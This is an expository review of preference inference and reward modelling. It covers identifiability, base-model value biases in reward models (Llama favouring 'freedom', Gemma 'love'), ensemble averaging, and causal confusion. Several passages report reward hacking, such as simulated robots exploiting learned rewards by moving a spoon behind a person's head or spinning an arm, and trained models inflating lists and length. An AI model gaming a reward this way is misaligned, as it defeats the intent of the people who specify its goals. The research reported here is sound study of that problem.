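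When a person's valuation of an option varies, "better" needs a definition. Suppose X is worth 1 more than Y to someone on 60 percent of occasions and 4 less on the other 40 percent. The person chooses X more often, although Y is worth more on average. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can help identify which option is worth more on average, without any assumption about the shape of this variation. If people decide faster when the difference is larger, this person will choose Y quickly and X slowly, so an observer who sees the response times should not infer a preference for X. The data do reveal a preference for X when a person chooses X more than half of the time and their choices of Y are comparatively slow. The method still assumes that people try to get what they value, because someone with the opposite values who always picked the less valuable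 option, and did so faster when the difference was larger, would produce the same choices and times.

Under other assumptions, an observer can identify a person's favourite option but not the rest of the ordering. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well, and whose average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. It shows that, in general, an observer can infer only the preferred action in each state. For example, a diner who has learned to always order the mushroom soup doesn't reveal how she ranks the other soups.

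*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which small errors in the planner have only small effects, and confirms this in simulations with several biases. Whether real people's planners meet those conditions is a separate question.

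### Learning a person's errors from known goals

An observer who knows what a person wants in some tasks can watch how the person falls short and apply the lesson elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or impatient in one of two ways, and each type also had a version with random errors. A neural network had to learn the planner. The researchers then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function:

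| What the program assumed or knew | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People err at random, less often when more is at stake | 79.7% |
| Planner unknown but close to rational | 86.4% |
| Planner unknown, true rewards given for 7,000 of 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| Planner unknown, no further help | 2.6% |

The program in the last row illustrates the theorem because it recovered almost none of the reward but predicted people's actions better. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72 percent of the actions in new mazes, compared with 64 percent for the program that assumed a planner close to rational. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a program has correctly inferred what someone wants.

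Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But when the simulated person was perfectly rational, the program that learned the planner with known rewards recovered 87 percent of the reward, while a program with the correct exact model recovered 98 percent.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, take the idea further by training a program to match behaviour to rewards directly, without modelling a planner. After training on 1,280 simulated robot tasks with known rewards, the program could infer that an arm should pick up an object and put it in place, although the demonstrator only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the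 wrong place, as long as the goal's location could still be inferred from the mistake. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, it does as well as any method could with the same behaviour.

Learning a person's biases from tasks where their goals are known is the strongest reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, because known goals are data that behaviour alone cannot supply. The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, but a person who makes few mistakes in a delivery game may still make many when choosing a pension. Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that people have the same bias across many tasks. The method also needs a source of known goals. Researchers can set them in a simulation or pay participants for points in a laboratory, but for most of what people care about, the observer would first have to know the preferences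 they are trying to infer.

If an observer knows how a person errs, the errors can reveal preferences that rational choices would not. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

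Researchers who study AI systems face the same choice of assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers language models' preferences in games together with how imperfectly they act on them. It specifies a form for the utility function and a model of how the players plan. It notes that the value of an action can change with assumptions about planning or the other player, even if preferences stay the same.

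### Looking at how choices come about

Evidence about the process behind a choice can separate explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and would lose only to four tens, an unlikely hand that Bob has been betting as if he had. Alice calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe from his confident manner that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

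If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call when the chance is below one half. The first program suggests that she wants money and the second that she wants Bob. Finding that the brain represents values and uses them in planning could also count against the explanation without goals.

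But the observer has to know that one quantity in the program stands for Alice's chance of winning. Variable names may make this clear in a program written by people, but a brain has no such labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of a brain would not be enough without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. The reversed pair is especially hard to exclude because a mechanism that maximises a quantity also minimises its negative. The observer still has to assume that people want what their brains steer towards.

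In practice, we could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds losing hands and calls with winning ones, most people would conclude that she wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion depends on normative assumptions, and it is convincing because almost everyone shares them.

### Hidden preferences or no preferences

The argument so far has assumed that there is a fact about the true reward function, which behaviour does not reveal. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes this case from one in which no such fact exists. A theory is underdetermined by the evidence if it is consistent with the evidence but does not follow from it. A choice between theories is indeterminate if, in addition, no independent fact makes one of them correct. In List's usage, a theory can be underdetermined because there are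 too few answers, or because the answers are of the wrong kind, even if their number is unlimited.

List takes the distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever an English speaker would say "Rabbit!". The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no fact about the speakers determines which it means. He thought physical theories can also go beyond all possible evidence, but that one of them may still be true.

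Preferences could resemble either case. If Alice knows that she wants the money, there is a fact about her goals, even if the observer cannot discover it from one hand of poker. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defends a view closer to indeterminacy, arguing that people act by completing patterns learned from their social environment and construct their preferences in each context. It says this one mechanism explains everything that utility functions explain, so Occam's razor favours doing without them. On this view, a person resembles the degenerate pair with zero reward, because a process produces their behaviour with no fixed goal behind it. The argument may be a good reason to predict people in this way, but it doesn't establish what someone who wants to help them should aim for.

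The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as having beliefs and goals when this helps to predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and that the best attribution for this purpose may differ from the best one for prediction.

We could still attribute preferences despite indeterminacy. List observes that people translate successfully by using conventions to choose one translation, and he suggests two ways to do the same for utility. We can give certain states a fixed meaning, for example by treating severe deprivation as equally bad for everyone, or we can assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. "People choose the better option more often than not" is an assumption of the second kind. A realist would accept it only if it is true. A pragmatist could adopt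 it as a sound method, but then there may be no true reward function against which to measure regret.

The answer may also differ from one pair of options to another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers often force people to choose between options they cannot compare because each is better by a different standard. Someone whose weighting of the two standards changes from day to day might choose A 80 times and B 20 times without preferring either option or making any mistake. Letting people answer "I can't compare them" would help only if the observer assumes that they say so when it is true.

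## Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different base models

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually assume that people's errors in comparing texts follow the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the texts' scores to people's answers. That assumption doesn't determine the scores of texts that nobody compared. A neural network assigns those scores, and they depend partly on the language model the developers started from.

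### How developers make a reward model

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people or another AI system pick the better one. The developers then take a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and add a linear layer that outputs a single score. They adjust the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The finished reward model can score any text, and developers can use it to train another language model to write texts that score highly.

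The comparisons cover a tiny share of the possible texts. Unified Feedback, a large public collection, has about 850,000 comparisons and therefore at most 1.7 million answers. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (words, word fragments and symbols), which can form more than 10^54 different ten-token answers.

The base model can determine how a reward model ranks texts that the training comparisons leave unranked. Suppose the base model turns each text into two numbers, called features, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. Both weights start at 0, and the only training comparison is "polite answer over rude answer". One base model represents the polite answer as (1, 0), the rude one as (0, 0), the word "love" as (1, 0) and the word "freedom" as (0, 1). Training moves the weights only in the direction of the difference between the features of the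 two compared texts, which is (1, 0). The first weight rises and the second stays at 0, so "love" scores higher than "freedom". If another base model swaps the features of those two words, the same training produces a reward model that fits the comparison equally well but scores "freedom" higher.

Real base models have thousands of features, and developers usually adjust the base model as well as the scoring layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers, each with only 2,048 weights, on one frozen Gemma model.

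### Equal accuracy, different choices

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training in which it gives the preferred text the higher score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) showed that accuracy can hide large differences between reward models. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model learns from. They then trained five reward models from each version, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

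At the largest size, the 25 models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then let pairs of these models choose the best of several new texts written by a language model. The table shows how often the two made the same choice:

| Texts to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different seeds | Assistant's answers, same pretraining seed | Assistant's answers, different seeds | Chance |
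|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% | 3% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked 22 percent of the pairs of summaries in opposite orders. Agreement fell further after a language model was trained to score highly on one of the reward models, because its texts became less similar to those in the comparisons.

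Two reward models with equal accuracy can still disagree on the held-out pairs. If each is right on about 71.4 percent of the pairs, they could agree on anywhere from 43 to 100 percent, depending on how much their errors overlap.

### "Love" and "freedom"

Base models from different companies differ in much more than a seed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) show some of the consequences in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten leading public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons. The one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

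Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. They used the same ten models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, and expanded the set of questions to 54. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. They measured values with two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "love"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

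When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists consider moderate. If the rankings are normally distributed, a random ranking from the group that favours a category will be higher than a random ranking from the other group about 61 percent of the time.

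Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models both had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

On the second list, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that some of these scores reflect the words themselves more than how well they answer the question.

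### Tracing the difference to the base models

The public models do not isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, and their developers used various sets of comparisons. The 2026 study therefore examined the base models directly. Using each base model's next-token probabilities, the researchers ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely the model was to give them as the answer. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion. The same was true of the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on instructions or preferences.

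They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Training a model on a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with r. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward that would turn the first into the second. If the first assigns probability p to an answer and the second assigns it q, this reward is log q − log p, up to scale and an added constant.

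On its own, the formula exaggerates differences between the models on answers that neither would ever give. Suppose p and q are 0.01 and 0.5 for "freedom", but 10^−12 and 10^−9 for a fragment of code. The log differences are 3.9 and 6.9, so the code ranks above "freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the average of p and q, which gives about 1 for "freedom" and almost 0 for the code.

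They applied this measure to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. Of the 85,517 tokens the two share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How many comparisons it takes to close the gap

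To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from these two small models with identical settings. They used either 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. They also trained reward models from Qwen, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and examined two public models that Rui Yang and colleagues had trained on far more data.

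| Base models | Comparisons | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 53,000 | Open, but smaller with more data |
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Open |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Mostly gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Open |
| Gemma and Llama (public models) | More than 630,000 | Wide open |

During training on the Skywork comparisons, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The gap between the models narrowed at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training. The number of comparisons had a considerable effect, but the collection they came from made little difference.

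About 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap between one pair of base models on one pair of values. That result doesn't carry over to Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did. Qwen's gap seemed to widen slightly during training on Skywork. The public models are harder to interpret because their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

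The smaller data sets underdetermined the ranking of agency words against communion words, at least for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen, it is unclear whether more comparisons of the same kind would close the gap or whether such comparisons contain too little information about these words.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how language models weigh honesty against kindness, for instance when a friend has baked a bad cake. They trained models in eight ways, combining two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The balance between honesty and kindness changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to have a larger lasting effect than the data or the method.

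### From single words to full answers

The gap between "love" and "freedom" may overstate how differently two reward models judge an essay. People mostly compare sentences and paragraphs, so one-word answers lie far from the training data, and the base model should have more influence on their scores than on those of ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues reply that longer answers show the same patterns, citing their 2025 study. In that study, an automated search found high-scoring token sequences, and some, such as "LOVE" and "LIFE" surrounded by formatting marks, resembled the single words. But the search for two- and three-token answers used only one Gemma-based model, so it can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer text.

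A broader test in the same study used more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors compare them in pairs. The names averaged about two words. On average, two of the ten reward models ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

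The evidence from full answers supports the general claim that the base model matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed about whole summaries and replies, although the base models differed only by seed. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 base models on the same data, and found that replacing the usual Llama model with the best one of similar size raised accuracy by 3 to 14 percent. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which reward models pick the best of four full answers, those based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at mathematics than those based on Llama models ten times as large.

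However, these results concern skill more than values. Nobody has yet shown that a Llama-based reward model prefers essays about independence while a Gemma-based one, trained on the same comparisons, prefers essays about friendship. In the 2026 study, the researchers claimed that the bias reaches the language models trained with these rewards, based on which tokens score highest, but they didn't train a language model to check.

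Tests on full answers also provide better evidence about what held-out accuracy can predict. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly (0.87) with how well a model picked the best of 16 answers. But when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different base models, accuracy poorly predicted the results of reinforcement learning, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model.

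One likely reason is that, during training, the reward model scores texts unlike those in the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these texts all come from the current language model, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be misleading. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the prompts of *RewardBench 2* was negatively correlated with the quality of the language model that each reward model produced. Held-out accuracy measures agreement on the kinds of text that people compared, so two reward models can have the same accuracy and still score other kinds of text differently.

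### What averaging can correct

If reward models make different mistakes, one remedy is to train several, called an ensemble, and average their scores. An ensemble resembles UTA-GMS, which keeps every utility function that fits the comparisons, but it contains only a few of those functions. If its members disagree about the order of a pair, the comparisons leave that order open. The members can also agree on a pair whose order is open, because the ensemble leaves out other functions that fit.

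Scores from different models need adjustment before they are combined. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so the comparison graph is not connected, and each model's scores for a prompt can include a different arbitrary constant. This doesn't affect a ranking by the average, but it makes the median or the lowest score meaningless, since the lowest may come from the model with the smallest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. The spread of the scores also matters. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the variance was about 12 in one public model and below 0.001 in another, so the second would barely affect a plain average.

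With these precautions, averaging helps. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summary with an ordinary one. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90 percent with five that had different pretraining seeds.

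But averaging did not correct mistakes that all five models shared. In the training comparisons, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50 percent of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, and became shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual accuracy.

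Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this limit mathematically. If each of J models makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20 percent of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 60 percent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50 percent. In one audit of real models, four together were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

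They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the models' scores alone. Suppose every model gives lists one extra point. The scores and the disagreements between models are the same whether lists really are one point better or every model overrates them by one point. The size of the shared error therefore cannot be identified without outside evidence, such as new human judgments or a program that checks the answers.

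The gains from combining reward models can be modest where outside evidence exists. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts by a weak language model at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single model's score. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

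The leanings an ensemble inherits from base models depend on which reward models it includes. Averaging a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would produce a compromise between agency and communion, but the comparisons don't show that people want that compromise. Adding a Qwen-based model would shift the average towards communion. An ensemble of the most popular reward models would probably lean towards Llama's preferences, because Llama was the base of half of the top 30 models on the original RewardBench in December 2024.

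*Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies groups of language models that grade answers, warns that discarding the texts on which models disagree could remove cases in which one model correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

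## Features that vary together in the compared options

The choice of options to compare can leave a reward model's ranking undetermined, even if the base model and all other settings stay fixed. If the preferred summary is always longer and more accurate, the answers cannot show whether people value length or accuracy. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner credits a feature that merely accompanies the one people care about.

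### One known sum and two unknown weights

Suppose a person compares cups of tea, and every cup contains as many spoonfuls of milk as of sugar. A cup's score is a weighted sum of the two amounts, and the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They choose a cup with one spoonful of each over a plain cup 73 percent of the time, so the two weights add up to 1. Comparing more such cups reveals nothing else about the weights. They could be 1 for sugar and 0 for milk, or 3 for sugar and −2 for milk, which would mean the person dislikes milk.

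A common inductive bias is to choose the smallest weights that fit, meaning those with the lowest sum of squares. Here they are 0.5 and 0.5. If the observer now records milk in half-spoonfuls, all the numbers for milk double, and the smallest weights become 0.2 for a spoonful of sugar and 0.4 for a half-spoonful of milk. A full spoonful of milk therefore adds 0.8. This reverses the ranking of two new cups:

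| Unit for milk | Score of one spoonful of sugar, no milk | Score of 0.6 spoonfuls of milk, no sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Spoonful | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Half-spoonful | 0.2 | 0.48 |

The cups and the answers are the same in both rows, so the unit of measurement alone determines which new cup ranks higher. Training both weights from 0, as in the example of "love" and "freedom", gives the same results.

Rescaling all features to have the same spread would remove the effect of units, but the equal shares for sugar and milk would then come from the rescaling rule, which the person's answers don't support either. The rule also fails if the records list milk twice, for example by volume and by weight, because milk then gets two thirds of the total and the cup with milk ranks higher again.

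An experiment with simulated robot arms suggests that encoding matters for neural networks too. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons in which the better attempt always handled the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. After the researchers swapped the colours, the share of cube-pulling pairs ordered correctly fell from 100 percent to 87 percent for a model that received numerical descriptions of the scene, and to 5 percent for one that received images. The two models also used different kinds of network, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference.

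### How often comparisons separate two features

Features are seldom perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, calculate how much information remains when they are strongly correlated. If both features favour the same option, any reward function with positive weights on both predicts the same answer. Only pairs in which the features conflict provide information about the relative weights. If the differences between the two options are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

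1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two features favor different options in 50 percent of pairs when they are uncorrelated and in about 14 percent when their correlation is 0.9. Suppose the true weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and a learner swaps them. With uncorrelated features, the learner is wrong about 30 percent of pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, it is wrong about 7 percent, although it misjudges half of the pairs in which the features favor different options.

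According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, perfect correlation between features in the compared options makes the features' weights non-identifiable from those comparisons, while strong correlation only means that more comparisons are needed.

They tested the effect of strong correlation on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses with scores from 0 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label the comparisons. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations between the two features. The reward models received a language model's numerical representation of each text, but not the scores. The table shows their accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on pairs in which the two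 features conflict:

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The conflicting pairs are harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated features, so the best measure of the damage from correlation is the fall from 64.5 to 57.8 percent in the last column. Accuracy on familiar pairs falls by less than two points, so a developer who checks only those pairs would hardly notice the damage. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. The experiment uses an artificial reward, so it doesn't show how people weigh the two qualities.

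A feature of the options can also be correlated with who judges them. People who want help mostly write ordinary requests, while people who test a model's safety write harmful ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data in which the type of prompt matched the judge's aim in 50 to 100 percent of cases, then tested them on mismatched cases. When 90 percent of the training cases matched, the best design, which discourages the network from encoding the judge's aim, reached 58.9 percent accuracy, compared with 55.9 percent for the simplest one. When all of them matched, so that no comparison broke the pattern, the same design reached 53.5 percent and had no advantage.

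### Robots rewarded for apparent progress

Causal confusion is harmless as long as the features keep varying together. Any weights that add up to 1 correctly rank cups with equal amounts of sugar and milk. But a program that searches for the highest score will look for options that separate the features. If it gives milk a weight of 0.8 and sugar 0.2, and can add at most two spoonfuls in total, it will add two spoonfuls of milk and no sugar.

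In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated robots. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled according to a known true reward. The models ordered 93 to 98 percent of new pairs correctly. But robots trained on the learned rewards reached a target in only 10 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for robots trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60 versus 99 percent for feeding a person, and 1 versus 97 percent for scratching an itch.

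In the feeding task, most of the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fell together. The reward model relied on the signed difference, which becomes negative behind the mouth. The robot could therefore raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

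Reward models for real robots make similar mistakes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models give too much credit to failed attempts because their developers train them mainly on successful ones. They tested three models:

- ReWind learns from expert demonstrations and artificially altered versions of them.
- GVL asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score images from a video.
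- Dopamine is a vision-language model that its developers trained further to predict progress.

The test used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites evaluate robots. Each task had two to six attempts, which an evaluator had scored from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues measured how often a model ordered two attempts as the evaluator did, leaving out ties, so guessing would give 50 percent agreement. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72 to 77 percent of pairs when the robot had to pick up and place an object, but on only 52 to 62 percent when it had to use a tool.

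In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid off a bowl without hitting the bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave it high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. ReWind's training shows how this can happen. For a successful video, ReWind learns to predict a reward at each moment equal to the share of the video that has already played. Time, visible progress and careful execution increase together in such videos, so they do little to teach the model to treat a spill as a setback.

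Correlated features leave the same gap in these models' training data, although the models don't learn primarily from human comparisons. Another possible explanation is that cameras don't capture important information, such as how hard a robot presses. Tian and colleagues reply that people recognise these failures without feeling the forces.

More direct evidence comes from showing GVL examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions helped little. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether such examples help with kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

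Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used failures on a much larger scale, training a reward model on more than a million attempts, many of them failed, by 21 types of robot. They generated the comparisons automatically. Some paired an expert's attempt with a failed one, and others paired a video with a version in which part of it ran backwards. In relative terms, the model was 32 percent better than earlier ones at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. They also cut all videos to the same number of images so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. They could remove that correlation because they had thought of it, but a comparison between an expert's attempt and a failed one still doesn't show which of the many differences between them matters.

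### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct remedy is to compare options that differ in only one feature. In the tea example, comparing a cup with sugar but no milk against a plain cup would determine the weight of sugar, and subtracting that weight from the known sum would give the weight of milk.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, apply this idea to a robot that should keep away from a laptop but not from the cup beside it. If a person pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup. None of the models they tested could learn from such corrections which object mattered. In their alternative, the robot repeats the same movement while the person moves the laptop, so only the laptop's position can explain the change. One model then learned approximately the right rule. It relied on properties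 the researchers had chosen, such as each object's type and its distance from the robot's hand. The other models did worse. The researchers supplied the corrections themselves.

Texts are harder to change in this way because a rewrite that adds detail usually also adds length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite the result again without it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in the chosen feature. Reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4 percent of such pairs. Further training on pairs of this kind reduced the figure to 32.5 percent.

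In the additional training pairs, the exaggerated version was always labelled as worse. That label is reasonable for vagueness but less so for lists, which the human judges often preferred. The researchers had therefore decided in advance which features to separate and that more of each was worse.

*DynaCF* (2026) starts from a similar list. It removes formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases from the preferred answer and measures how much the reward model's score gap changes. If there is no valid rewrite, it sets the measured sensitivity to 0, so a comparison can look safe only because its features are hard to separate. Some features may be almost impossible to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity, since few answers are both complete and short.

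People can also state their reasons. In the experiment with the cubes, Hwang and colleagues added the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison and trained the model to explain the preference by features related to that reason. After the colour swap, this model was 82 percent accurate on the task of picking up a cube, compared with 60 percent for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy with reasons to 91 percent but barely helped the models without reasons.

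The reasons worked partly because the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. From one task alone, the model could have associated "larger" with red. Using the same reason in both tasks made size the only consistent explanation. Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons automatically, but people may give incomplete or mistaken ones.

### Asking where fitting models disagree

An observer who doesn't know which features to separate can train several models that fit the answers so far, then ask about options that the models rank differently. For the tea, one model might give all the weight to sugar and another all of it to milk. Both rank cups with equal amounts of sugar and milk in the same order, but they rank a cup with only sugar and a cup with only milk in opposite orders.

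In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested a method of this kind in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops, so a learner may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Their method chooses the attempt whose rank would reveal most about the reward model's weights, then inserts it into a sorted list.

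With the same number of questions, the sorted-list method had the highest average return in five of six tasks, although the statistical evidence was modest. Choosing informative pairs without building a sorted list was often no better than the standard method. In the simplest task, the average return was 18.1 with the sorted list, 12.9 with the standard method and 7.3 with informative pairs alone.

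The method can find a conflict between features only if some available options contain one. In three of the tasks, the misleading pattern held in 90 percent of the training environments, which left some exceptions to ask about. New behaviour can supply more exceptions, but it doesn't always correct the reward. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons that included attempts by the latest version of their robot. After 50 rounds, the robot still performed poorly, even though the reward model predicted preferences accurately.

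The models must also be able to represent the feature that matters. In the itch-scratching task, the learned reward failed even when the inputs contained enough information to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch. Performance improved sharply once Tien and colleagues added "scratched" as a separate feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider it unrealistic to list every relevant feature of a text, and warn that omitting one can distort the estimated effects of the others.

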